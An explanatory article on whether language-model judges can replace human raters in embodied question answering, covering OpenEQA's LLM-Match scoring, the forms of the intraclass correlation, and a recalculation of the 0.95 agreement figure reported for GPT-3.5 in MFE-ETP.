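# Can a Language Model Replace Human Raters in Embodied Question Answering? Intraclass Correlation and the Validity of Automatic Scores

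## How free-form answers about a physical scene are scored

In embodied question answering (EQA), a model answers questions in ordinary language about a real or simulated place, using what a camera has recorded there. The model might run on smart glasses whose wearer has lost some keys, or on a robot that can go and look for them. Researchers treat EQA both as a useful application and as a test of how well a model understands its surroundings. Because the answers are free text, a person or another language model has to score each one. Most recent benchmarks use a language model, called a judge. Whether a judge can replace human raters depends partly on what it reads before it scores an answer, and on how researchers use the scores.

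*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) set a pattern for scoring that later benchmarks follow. It has 1,636 questions about more than 180 real environments, mostly homes and offices. Eight AI researchers watched video tours of these environments and wrote questions that a user might plausibly ask, along with the answers. One question is "What is below the white plastic storage bin?", and the answer is "Two microwaves." Another asks whether a second cookie jar would fit on the cookie-jar shelf, and the answer is yes. Two more people then checked every question against the video, and the team removed any that either of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. The human-written answers to the remaining questions are the reference answers.

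OpenEQA poses its questions in two settings. In one, the model answers from a recording of a tour, as smart glasses would have to. For some scenes, the recording is only the first 30 seconds of a video that a person made while walking around with a depth camera. In the other setting, which reuses 557 of the questions, the model gets no recording. It starts in a simulator at the point where the tour began and has to choose where to go before it answers. The annotators wrote their questions from the recorded tours, so those recordings contain the evidence, but an exploring agent can answer without having gone near the object in question. Majumdar and colleagues therefore report a second figure for exploring agents. If the agent's path is longer than a reference path, this figure multiplies the credit for the answer by the reference path's length divided by the agent's. A correct answer after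 a path twice as long as the reference gets half the credit.

### Why neither string matching nor people will do

The simplest scorer would check whether the answer and the reference are the same string. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues about a storage bin, the reference is "Two microwaves" and the model answers "microwave". Exact matching scores this zero, the same as it would score "a bicycle". Accepting any answer that contains the key word doesn't help much, because "no microwaves" would then pass. Questions about location are even harder to score by matching words, because correct answers can name different objects. A toaster can be both to the right of the stove and to the left of the fridge. For such questions the team collected four additional answers, five in all, but no list will contain every correct description of a toaster's position.

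Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem, but they test something easier. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) put 1,400 spatial questions about photographs to vision-language models (models that take images as well as text), both with and without answer options. The models' accuracy was 23 percentage points lower on average without the options. Human accuracy fell by about as much, from 87.6% to 64.9%. Some of the fall is expected, since random guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, but a benchmark meant to measure what a robot would actually say to its owner can't supply the options.

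Majumdar and colleagues regard human raters as the gold standard, but too slow and expensive for routine benchmarking. Scoring one system's answers to all of OpenEQA takes 1,636 judgments from a single rater, or 6,544 from four, and every new or revised model must be scored afresh. To test whether their automatic judge could be trusted, the team had four people score 300 answers. *WorldLines* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must remember events over long periods, had five annotators score 80. In both cases people checked only a small sample, and confidence in the remaining scores depends on that sample.

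### What goes into the judge and what comes out

In OpenEQA, the judge scores one answer at a time. Its prompt, printed in full in the supplement to *OpenEQA*, begins with instructions to return a whole number from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the response perfectly matches the reference answer (or any additional answers provided) and 1 means that it is completely different from all of them. The prompt then gives three examples. When the question is whether it is overcast and the reference is "no", the response "yes" gets a 1. When the question is whether there are drapes to the right of the bed and the reference is "yes", the response "yes" gets a 5. When the question is who is standing at the table and the reference is "woman", the response "Jessica" gets a 3. The prompt ends with the actual question, its reference answer and the model's response.

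The prompt defines only the two ends of the scale, and its only guide to the scores in between is the example answer "Jessica". No rule covers an answer with the right object and the wrong count, so the judge must decide whether "microwave" deserves a 3 or a 4, as would a human rater with the same instructions. The Jessica example is also a little odd, because the answer gets half the credit even though nothing in the prompt establishes whether the woman at the table is called Jessica.

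Half, because of the way the marks become a percentage. Majumdar and colleagues call the result LLM-Match ("LLM" for large language model) and define it as

C = (1/N) × Σ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%,

where N is the number of answers and σᵢ is the judge's mark for answer i. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose a model answers three questions and the judge gives 5, 3 and 1. The credits are 1, 0.5 and 0, their average is 0.5, and C is 50%. A model with three middling answers, marked 3, 3 and 3, also ends up with 50%. LLM-Match is therefore not the percentage of questions that a model got right, although it is easy to read it that way.

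Small changes to the formula can change the score considerably. In *EmbodiedBrain*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on EXPRESS-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that an agent answers after exploring. They also used marks from 1 to 5, but divided each mark by 5 without first subtracting 1. Under that rule, the marks 5, 3 and 1 average 60%, and an agent that gets every question wrong still scores 20%. The same marks that gave their agent 78.8% would give it about 73.5% under OpenEQA's formula.

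### Judges that see the scene and judges that don't

OpenEQA's judge receives only text, with no video or map of the scene. *MFE-ETP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) also used a text-only judge, OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5, to score answers about household scenes. GPT-3.5 scored answers that take a fairly constrained form, such as naming objects or putting images in order, while human scorers rated the household plans that models wrote, because a plan often has no single correct version. The paper reports an intraclass correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's scores and human ones, which measures how closely the two sets of scores agree.

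Newer benchmarks use newer models as judges. Wasi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, mark the free-form answers about photographs. *WorldLines* has GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 3. *ScoutVLA* (2026), in which a drone answers questions from the air, averages the marks of Qwen3-VL, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1, three models from different Chinese developers, in the hope that their biases differ. *EgoErrorVQA* (2026), on mistakes in first-person videos, averages the marks of two much smaller open models so that others can repeat the scoring cheaply.

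Some of these judges can process images but are given only text. In *ScoutVLA*, for example, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL sees just the question, the reference and the answer. Text-only judging was necessary with GPT-3.5, but it is now a choice. *EgoErrorVQA* argues that having the judge compare only the meaning of two sentences leaves less room for subjective judgment. *EmbodiedExploreGym* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its judge, Qwen3.8-Max, compares an answer with a hidden list of reference facts and reports which of them the answer matched, missed or contradicted. The drawback is that the score depends completely on the reference. If the annotator counted two microwaves and there were three, the judge will mark down a model that counted correctly.

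Other teams do show the judge images. Du and colleagues gave theirs, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the last camera view before the agent answered, along with the question, the reference and the answer. It returns the mark from 1 to 5 and a separate rating of 0, 0.5 or 1 for whether the view supports the answer. The second rating goes into their measure of path efficiency but not into the 78.8%, so an answer with no visual support can still earn full marks there. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also drove the agent in this test, so one copy of the model marked another copy's answers. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, supply the images too. Their judge is GPT-5, which they picked from five candidates after comparing each with human experts. It scores whether a robot has recognised a hazard and proposed a safe way of dealing with it, rather than EQA answers, and comparing sentences alone would probably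 not be enough for that.

### Four questions about a judge

People who say a judge "works" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A judge may be called reliable because it gives the same mark when it scores the same answer twice. Reliability is how far scores repeat across raters, occasions or versions of a test. A judge that gives every answer a 3 is perfectly repeatable but useless, so this kind of reliability is only a minimum requirement.

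Agreement with human raters can mean that the judge puts answers in the same order as people do, or that it gives them the same scores. If human raters give three answers 5, 4 and 2, and the judge gives them 4, 3 and 1, the order is identical, but LLM-Match is 66.7% from the human scores and 41.7% from the judge's. If the judge is equally harsh on every model, the ranking of models doesn't change. But a statement like "GPT-4V scored 49.6% on OpenEQA and people scored 86.8%" uses the scores themselves, so it needs absolute agreement, meaning that raters give the same scores.

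Or they may mean that the score measures what it is supposed to measure, in this case an understanding of the scene. This is validity, the degree to which evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of a score. Agreement between human raters and the judge doesn't establish validity, since both may be marking the same wrong thing. *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem without a judge, using 800 multiple-choice questions whose marking is not in dispute. Garg and colleagues sent an agent through 200 simulated episodes in which it had to find a target object and then answer questions about things along the route. It never reached a target, moved about a metre on average, and got stuck in most episodes. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, against 33.0% for chance. The same model answered 45.4% correctly without any images,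 using only the question, the options and the name of the target room. When given pictures from the proper route, it answered 57.4% correctly, so the route contained useful evidence that the agent hadn't gathered.

Free-form questions can be guessed in the same way too. Majumdar and colleagues found that GPT-4, without seeing the house, would answer "brown" when asked the colour of a staircase railing, and it was often right because many railings are brown. When it is right, a text-only judge and a human rater following the same instructions must both give the answer full marks, so they would agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues report their 0.95 in an appendix under the heading "validity analysis", but the figure measures agreement.

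Measured agreement also depends on the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts as one data point in the statistic. In this field it may be a single answer, the average over a category of questions, or a model's total. If people score two answers 5 and 1 and the judge scores both 3, the judge is off by two points on each answer, but its average matches the human average exactly. Zhang and colleagues compared averages for each category of question, so errors that cancel within a category do not affect their 0.95.

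## What the intraclass correlation measures

The 0.95 that Zhang and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which psychologists and medical researchers use to check whether different raters give the same things similar scores. Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others and partly because raters disagree. The ICC is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between the answers. It is close to 1 if a person and a judge both give "two microwaves" a 5 and "a bicycle" a 1, and close to 0 if two scores for the same answer differ as much as two scores for different answers.

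Different versions of the ICC can give very different results for the same scores. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, calculated six versions for a small table in which four raters had scored six items, and the results ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. The raters broadly agreed on which items were better, but one gave an average score of 7.7 and another 2.5. The versions differ in whether they count that gap as error, and in whether they measure the reliability of a single rater or of the average of all four. A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't name the version.

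### Items, raters and everything else

Suppose that every rater scores every item, where an item is usually one answer. The guidelines by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, treat each score as a sum of four parts:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + residual.

The item effect is the item's average score, over all the raters who might have scored it, minus the overall mean. The rater effect is how generous or harsh a rater is on average. The residual covers everything else, such as a lapse in attention or a rater's particular dislike of one answer. We can't separate these two causes when each rater scores each item only once.

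If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores. There are then two ways to define the share that belongs to the items:

absolute-agreement ICC = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(residual)]

consistency ICC = σ²(item) / [σ²(item) + σ²(residual)].

The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in how generously raters score as error, while the consistency ICC ignores them. Ten Hove and colleagues recommend absolute agreement when people compare a score with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, and consistency when only relative positions matter. An OpenEQA percentage therefore calls for absolute agreement, while consistency may be enough for ranking models.

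Writers on reliability often call the item variance "true" variance. Shrout and Fleiss more carefully describe a "so-called true score", meaning the average of many repeated ratings of one item. Therefore, if all the raters make the same mistake, for example because they relied on a wrong reference answer, that mistake becomes part of the item effect and counts as agreement.

### The formulas

Researchers estimate these variances from quantities called mean squares. For n items and k raters:

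- MSB (between items) is the variance of the items' average scores, multiplied by k.
- MSW (within items) is the variance of the scores that a single item received, averaged over all the items.
- MSR (between raters) is the variance of the raters' average scores, multiplied by n.
- MSE (error) is the variance that remains after removing the differences between items and between raters.

| Form | Reliability of one rater's score | Reliability of the average of k raters | Design it fits |
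|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | ICC(1,1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSW) | ICC(1,k) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB | A different set of raters for each item |
| Two-way, absolute agreement | ICC(A,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE + (k/n)(MSR − MSE)) | ICC(A,k) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n) | The same raters for every item, where the scores themselves matter |
| Two-way, consistency | ICC(C,1) = (MSB − MSE) / (MSB + (k − 1)MSE) | ICC(C,k) = (MSB − MSE) / MSB | The same raters for every item, where only relative scores matter |

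Shrout and Fleiss write ICC(2,1) for ICC(A,1) and ICC(3,1) for ICC(C,1). *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996) introduced the letters and extended the list to ten forms. Shrout and Fleiss had paired agreement with raters sampled from a larger group, and consistency with raters who are the only ones of interest. McGraw and Wong allowed all four combinations. Several of their forms share a formula and differ only in whether the result applies to other raters. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) misprints the formula for ICC(1,1), with k + 1 instead of k − 1, so using it to recalculate a published value would give the wrong result.

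### A judge that is one mark too generous

Suppose a person marks four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge marks them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient is exactly 1 because the two sets of marks rise together in a straight line.

For the ICC, start with the average mark for each answer: 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The variance of these averages is 1.67, and multiplying by the two raters gives MSB = 3.33. The two marks for each answer are one point apart, and two numbers one point apart have a variance of 0.5, so MSW = 0.5. The person's average mark is 2.5 and the judge's is 3.5. Those averages also have a variance of 0.5, and multiplying by the four answers gives MSR = 2. Once the judge's extra mark has been removed, the two raters match perfectly, so MSE = 0. Then

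ICC(1,1) = (3.33 − 0.5) / (3.33 + 0.5) = 0.74

ICC(A,1) = 3.33 / (3.33 + (2/4) × 2) = 0.77

ICC(C,1) = 3.33 / 3.33 = 1.

OpenEQA's LLM-Match formula converts the person's marks to 37.5% and the judge's to 62.5%. A gap of 25 percentage points can therefore occur with a perfect Pearson correlation and consistency ICC, and even with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.77, which many researchers would call good.

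### Which form fits people and a judge

The one-way form is for studies in which each item gets its own raters. For example, a crowdsourcing site might send each answer to whichever two workers are free. This design can't separate a worker's generosity from the residual. The formula treats raters as interchangeable, so it doesn't matter who gave which score.

A study that compares a fixed human panel with one named judge doesn't match that assumption. The judge scores every answer, and if it is generous, it is generous throughout. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that using the one-way formula anyway in effect subtracts the rater variance, divided by the number of raters, from both the numerator and the denominator of the absolute-agreement ratio. In the example, the item variance is 1.67 and the rater variance is 0.5, so the ratio falls from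 1.67/2.17 = 0.77 to 1.42/1.92 = 0.74. The result estimates neither agreement nor consistency and is usually lower than both. The paper concludes that researchers shouldn't use the one-way form when raters differ systematically.

The two-way agreement form tests whether raters are interchangeable, which is much closer to the question of whether a judge can replace a person. But it usually assumes that the raters are a random sample from a larger group, and GPT-3.5 isn't a random draw from a population of human annotators. The alternative is to treat the raters as fixed, meaning that they are the only ones of interest. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that this is seldom if ever right, because other people could nearly always have done the rating. Their argument is persuasive for the human panel but less so for the judge, since a benchmark may name one model as its official scorer. None of the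 standard forms combines a fixed judge with a sample of people.

Liljequist and colleagues point out that ICC(A,1) has the same formula whether the raters are fixed or random, and so does ICC(C,1). They recommend calculating all three single-rater forms. If the three values are close, systematic differences between raters are small. If ICC(C,1) is clearly higher than ICC(A,1), some raters mark more generously than others, and a study should report both figures. For a judge, it would also help to report the average difference from the human marks, because a developer can correct a constant error once it is known.

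When all the raters go into one calculation, a high ICC may mostly reflect how well the people agree with each other. With four people and one judge, for example, only four of the ten pairs of raters include the judge. It is more informative to calculate the human panel's ICC separately and then compare the judge with the panel's average, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* for scores on general language tasks. The raters also have to work independently. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that scores can't be used to measure reliability once raters have discussed and adjusted them, and the same would apply if people saw the judge's score before giving their own.

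Whether to use the single or average form depends on how researchers will use the scores. If one judge will mark each answer, the single form applies, even if a dozen people took part in the reliability study. Averaging reduces error, sometimes greatly. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which 30 observers rated 15 people. The average of all 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, but the reliability of a single observer, which the study didn't report, was below 0.30. A benchmark like *ScoutVLA*, which averages three judges, could reasonably use an average form to describe how well that average would repeat with other judges. But the formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If all three are generous in the same way, they will agree closely and still score answers higher than people would.

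Human raters often divide up the work, so that, say, two of eight people score each answer. An answer can then score higher simply because its raters were generous. Ten Hove and colleagues account for this by adding part of the rater variance back into the error term of the consistency ICC. That part grows as the overlap in raters between answers shrinks, and when there is no overlap, the consistency and agreement ICCs are equal.

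### The same error among more similar answers

Now suppose the person gives the marks 3, 4, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 5, 4 and 5. The judge is still exactly one mark too generous on every answer, and the LLM-Match scores are still 25 points apart, at 62.5% and 87.5%. MSW is still 0.5. But the answers are now more alike, so MSB falls from 3.33 to 0.67, and

ICC(1,1) = (0.67 − 0.5) / (0.67 + 0.5) = 0.14.

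The absolute-agreement ICC also falls, from 0.77 to 0.40, though the one-way ICC falls further because of the subtraction described above. The consistency ICC stays at 1 only because the judge's error is the same for every answer.

Irregular errors would lower the consistency ICC as well. Liljequist and colleagues show this by rewriting the ICC for raters with no systematic differences as

ICC = 1 / (1 + (σ(residual)/σ(item))²),

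where σ is a standard deviation, the square root of a variance. If the typical error is half as large as the spread of the items, the ICC is 0.80. Keep the error the same, halve the spread of the items, and the ICC drops to 0.50.

An ICC therefore describes a judge on a particular set of answers. The same judge could get a high ICC on a mixture of excellent and absurd answers and a low one on the answers of a single strong model, most of which deserve a 4 or a 5. This makes it risky to compare ICCs across benchmarks, or to assume that an ICC measured on older models' answers will hold for newer ones. Koo and Li advise researchers to use at least 30 varied items and at least three raters. Varied items are suitable if the judge will score similarly varied answers in use. But if it will be used to separate two good models, a very varied sample will overstate how well it can do that.

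Ten Hove and colleagues suggest that the standard error of measurement may be more informative than an ICC for scores that people read as absolute quantities. The standard error gives the typical error in marks and doesn't change just because the answers become more or less alike.

### Confidence intervals and p-values

An ICC calculated from a sample of answers is an estimate. Liljequist and colleagues simulated thousands of studies to see how much such estimates differ from the true value. For three raters with no systematic differences between them and an observed ICC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.55 to 0.94 with 10 items and about 0.74 to 0.85 with 100.

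For the one-way form, Shrout and Fleiss give an interval that is fairly easy to calculate. Let F = MSB/MSW. Divide F by the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom to get F(low). Multiply F by the 97.5th percentile with those degrees of freedom reversed to get F(high). The interval runs from

(F(low) − 1) / (F(low) + k − 1) to (F(high) − 1) / (F(high) + k − 1).

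In the first example, F is 3.33/0.5 = 6.67. The two percentiles are 9.98 and 15.10, and the interval runs from −0.20 to 0.98. Four answers are far too few to tell a useless judge from an excellent one. (The ICC can be negative in a sample when raters differ more about the same item than the items differ from each other.)

The usual significance test gives the probability of an F at least this large if the true ICC were zero. For these four answers the p-value is 0.049, which is significant at the conventional 0.05 level. The interval still includes zero because it allows for error in both directions, while the test counts only positive agreement. In larger samples, a smaller ICC is enough for significance. With two raters and 300 answers, the number in OpenEQA's human check, an observed ICC of about 0.1 would be significant. A judge that gave marks at random would have an expected ICC of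 zero, so a significant result is evidence only that the judge does better than random marking, which is not enough to justify replacing human raters.

Koo and Li recommend testing the ICC against a useful minimum instead, which means checking the lower end of the interval. In their example, three raters score 30 people and the ICC is 0.932, with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965. They call values above 0.9 excellent, but because the interval extends below 0.9, they describe the reliability as "good" to "excellent".

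Adding more answers doesn't remove all the uncertainty about absolute agreement. When raters differ a lot in generosity, the result depends heavily on which raters took part, and two or three raters give little information about how much raters vary in general. Liljequist and colleagues simulated studies with 20 items and three raters whose generosity varied as much as the items did. The absolute-agreement ICC averaged 0.50, but the middle 95% of results ran from 0.16 to 0.83. More answers will give a precise comparison between one judge and the raters in the study, but more raters are needed to learn how the judge compares with other people.

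### Where "good" and "excellent" come from

Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They credit these bands to a clinical research textbook by Portney and Watkins. Another common set, usually traced to a 1994 article by Domenic Cicchetti, is more lenient: below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or more excellent. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore poor by the first set and fair by the second, and an ICC of 0.80 is good by the first and excellent by the second.

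Both sets remain in use. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* (2025), which assesses medical guidelines, calls an ICC above 0.74 excellent. *Annual noise exposure among Malaysian young adults* (2026) uses Koo and Li's bands, where 0.75 to 0.90 is only good. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, which reports on ratings of recorded speech, cites Koo and Li but prints the lenient bands. It calls its single-rater ICC of 0.751 good, although the printed bands would make it excellent. The same ratings have an ICC of 0.99 when averaged over raters, so the choice between single and average forms matters more here than the choice of labels.

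Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability, and they offer their bands as a rule of thumb for studies with enough varied items and raters. Liljequist and colleagues object that whether an ICC is high enough depends on how people will use the measurement. By their formula, the typical error is half the spread of the items at an ICC of 0.80, 23% at 0.95, and 10% at 0.99. An error of half the spread might be tolerable if a benchmark averages over a thousand answers and the errors are independent, but it would be a serious problem for a developer who wants to know which individual answers were wrong.

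Ten Hove and colleagues also object that researchers who want a favourable label can try several coefficients and report the best one. In Shrout and Fleiss's table of 24 ratings, for example, reliability is poor (0.17), moderate (0.71) or excellent (0.91) by Koo and Li's bands, depending on the coefficient. *Intraclass correlation coefficients* (2017), an article on their use in health research, criticises studies for often giving too few details about the ICC they report. Koo and Li ask authors to state the exact form, the software and the confidence interval. Ten Hove and colleagues also want the separate variances for items, raters and residual, so that readers can calculate the form that suits a different purpose.

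### Pearson, Spearman, kappa and alpha

Several other statistics appear in studies of judges. Here is what they give for the two examples above.

| Statistic | Person 1, 2, 3, 4; judge 2, 3, 4, 5 | Person 3, 4, 3, 4; judge 4, 5, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency ICC, single rater | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, single rater | 0.77 | 0.40 |
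| One-way ICC, single rater | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Cohen's kappa, squared differences | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Cohen's kappa, exact matches only | −0.23 | −0.33 |

Pearson's correlation ignores constant differences between raters and differences in how much of the scale they use. If a person scores three answers 1, 3 and 5 and a judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, Pearson's correlation is 1. The consistency ICC is 0.80, because the gaps between the judge's scores are half as large. Li and colleagues prefer the absolute-agreement ICC to Pearson's correlation for this reason. Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it is suitable for comparing two rankings of models but can't show whether a judge's percentages match those that people would have given.

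Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters on categories, such as correct and incorrect. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the proportion of items on which the raters agree and c is the proportion expected by chance. Basic kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, so a judge that always scores one mark too high gets a negative kappa. Weighted kappa counts larger differences more heavily, and if the weights are squared differences, it is usually close to the absolute-agreement ICC.

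Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement within items with the disagreement expected if all the scores were shuffled. It works with missing scores, any number of raters and several kinds of scale. With squared differences it behaves much like the one-way ICC, because both ignore which rater gave which score. It differs from Cronbach's alpha, which, as Shrout and Fleiss note, equals the consistency ICC for an average of raters.

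Kappa, like the ICC, depends on the mix of items. Suppose a person and a judge mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect and agree on 92 of them. If each marks 50 answers correct, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.84. If each marks 95 correct, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.16, even though they still agree on 92 answers.

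## Agreement on category averages: the GPT-3.5 study that reported 0.95

The 0.95 comes from MFE-ETP, a benchmark mainly about planning household tasks. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know why models that can read images still write poor plans for robots, so they also tested the skills a plan depends on, such as recognising objects, judging where things are and knowing which tool a job needs. They took 100 tasks, such as putting food in a freezer or clearing a table, from two collections of simulated household activities. From images of these tasks, they wrote 1,184 test cases in six formats.

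In 270 of the cases, the model has to write a plan. AI researchers scored each plan 1 if it was reasonable and could lead to the goal, and 0 otherwise. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, succeeded on only 19 of the 100 tasks when it had just a general description of the goal. This is the paper's main result, and the 0.95 doesn't apply to it because GPT-3.5 didn't score any plans.

GPT-3.5 scored the other 914 cases, most of which have constrained answers. The model being tested picks one or more options, puts images in order, or answers yes or no. In the one remaining format, it names objects in its own words, but the prompt includes the instruction "Answer with its name only, like 'Apple'", so a typical answer is "peach" or "broom". Answers like the description of a toaster's position, for which a judge is most useful, are rare.

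Zhang and colleagues note that all six models they tested sometimes ignored the required format. If models always followed the instructions, a simple program could mark most of the constrained answers. A judge is useful even for multiple-choice questions because it can recognise that "the bucket is on the bed" means option A. But recognising a reworded option is much easier than deciding whether two different descriptions of a kitchen are equally good.

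### Recalculating the 0.95

Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's scores for GPT-4V's answers against scores from five people. They report both averages for each of eight categories. The table lists them, with an example question from each category and the difference between the two averages.

| Category | Example | Human score (%) | GPT-3.5 score (%) | GPT-3.5 minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
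| Object type | What is the object in the red box? | 32.2 | 34.9 | +2.7 |
| Object property | Which properties does the object have? | 57.5 | 58.1 | +0.6 |
| Temporal | Put these images in chronological order. | 21.7 | 30.0 | +8.3 |
| Spatial | Where is the bucket relative to the bed? | 64.8 | 52.3 | −12.5 |
| Relevant object | Which tool should you use to sweep the floor? | 47.0 | 52.9 | +5.9 |
| Operation | Which action cleans the cabinets with a rag? | 78.8 | 71.2 | −7.6 |
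| Step sequence | Which sequence of steps cleans the window? | 37.5 | 37.0 | −0.5 |
| Goal | Is everything off the table? | 84.0 | 83.0 | −1.0 |

The paper calls its statistic "ICC1" and doesn't show the calculation, but the table contains everything needed to redo it. Treat the eight categories as the items, and the human panel and GPT-3.5 as two raters. The averages of the eight pairs have a variance of 405.7, and multiplying by two raters gives MSB = 811.4. The variance within a pair is half the squared difference between its two scores, and the average over the eight pairs is MSW = 20.4. The one-way formula then gives

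ICC(1,1) = (811.4 − 20.4) / (811.4 + 20.4) = 0.951.

The F statistic is MSB/MSW, or about 39.75 before rounding. With 7 and 8 degrees of freedom, its p-value is 0.000014.

The results match the published ICC of 0.95 and p-value of 0.000014. The p-value distinguishes the one-way test from the two-way test, which gives about 0.00006 on the same table. So the published statistic is a one-way ICC on eight pairs of averages, and it doesn't measure whether GPT-3.5 and the human raters accepted the same answers.

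The one-way ICC is usually a poor choice for comparing people with a fixed judge, but here it makes almost no difference. The absolute-agreement ICC is also 0.951, and the consistency ICC is 0.944. The values are close because GPT-3.5's ratings were about as high overall as the human ratings, averaging 52.4% over the eight categories compared with 52.9%.

The small number of categories matters more. With only eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is "good" to "excellent" on Koo and Li's scale. The interval also assumes that the eight categories are a random sample from a larger set, but they are all the categories the benchmark has.

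### Easy categories and hard ones

Human raters' scores for GPT-4V range from 21.7% on temporal questions to 84.0% on goal questions. A yes/no question about whether a task is finished is fairly easy, partly because guessing is right half the time. Putting four or five images in the correct order is much harder. The ICC counts this spread in difficulty as real variance between items, so a scorer can get a high ICC just by averaging low in hard categories and high in easy ones.

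The paper's own results can show how much this contributes. GPT-3.5 also scored answers to the same questions from MiniCPM, a small open model. If we compare MiniCPM's eight category averages with the human scores for GPT-4V, the ICC is 0.875 (p ≈ 0.0005), which would be good reliability by Koo and Li's bands. But the two sets of scores are for different models' answers, so this ICC can't measure agreement about any answer.

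GPT-3.5's scores for GPT-4V differ from the human scores by 4.9 points on average, compared with 8.1 points when MiniCPM's scores are used instead. So GPT-3.5's scores reflect something about GPT-4V's answers beyond the difficulty of the categories. But with eight pairs the comparison is imprecise, and the interval for the mismatched scores, from 0.54 to 0.97, overlaps most of the interval for the real ones.

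Leaving out the two categories with the highest human scores and the two with the lowest reduces the ICC to 0.78. The remaining four range from 37.5% to 64.8%, and the typical error is about the same as before (the square root of MSW is 4.9 points instead of 4.5). Four categories are too few to estimate an ICC well, but we would expect it to fall when the errors stay the same size and the items become more alike.

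*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol to score individual written answers about physical tasks from 0 to 100, including how to repair a faulty plan or recover from a failed step. Zhang and colleagues left similar answers to human raters. Three experts independently scored 900 of the benchmark's answers, ten from each of 15 models on each of six tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's scores differed from the experts' mean by 5.6 points on average, not much more than the 4.9 points in the MFE-ETP table, but the absolute-agreement ICC was 0.747.

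GPT-3.5's higher ICC, 0.95 against 0.747, is no reason to prefer it as a judge over the much newer GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.6-sol's error of 5.6 points is for single answers, while GPT-3.5's error of 4.9 points remains after averaging over many answers, which lets a judge's mistakes cancel out. The two benchmarks use different scales, so these errors aren't strictly comparable.

### What the scores can support

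The study supports some conclusions. GPT-3.5 was within three points of the human average in four of the eight categories, and within about half a point overall. In both sets of scores, GPT-4V did much better at recognising a finished task than at putting images in order. GPT-3.5 also gave GPT-4V and MiniCPM overall scores of 52.4% and 51.9%, while the next model, BLIP-2, got 28.0%. People didn't check BLIP-2's answers, but its deficit of more than 20 points is larger than any gap between GPT-3.5 and human scores in the table, so GPT-3.5 would have to score the models very unevenly to produce it by mistake. This was a reasonable check for a study that used GPT-3.5 as a cheap way to score short answers from six models.

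The study doesn't support finer comparisons. The overall scores of GPT-4V and MiniCPM differ by 0.5 points, and GPT-3.5's overall score for GPT-4V differs from the human raters' by the same amount.

Comparisons within a category can change more. On spatial questions, GPT-3.5 gave MiniCPM 65.5% and GPT-4V 52.3%, a lead of 13.2 points. If we replace GPT-4V's score with the human score of 64.8%, the lead shrinks to 0.7 points. On temporal questions, GPT-3.5 gave GPT-4V 30.0%, the highest score of the six models. The human score of 21.7% would put GPT-4V fifth, ahead of only InstructBLIP.

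These substitutions don't give the correct ranking, because only GPT-4V has human scores. GPT-3.5 may have scored MiniCPM's spatial answers too low by just as much, in which case MiniCPM would still be well ahead. Or it may have scored only GPT-4V's answers too low, perhaps because of how they were worded. The paper concludes that MiniCPM and GPT-4V each lead in one of the two skills, but people would have to score both models to check this.

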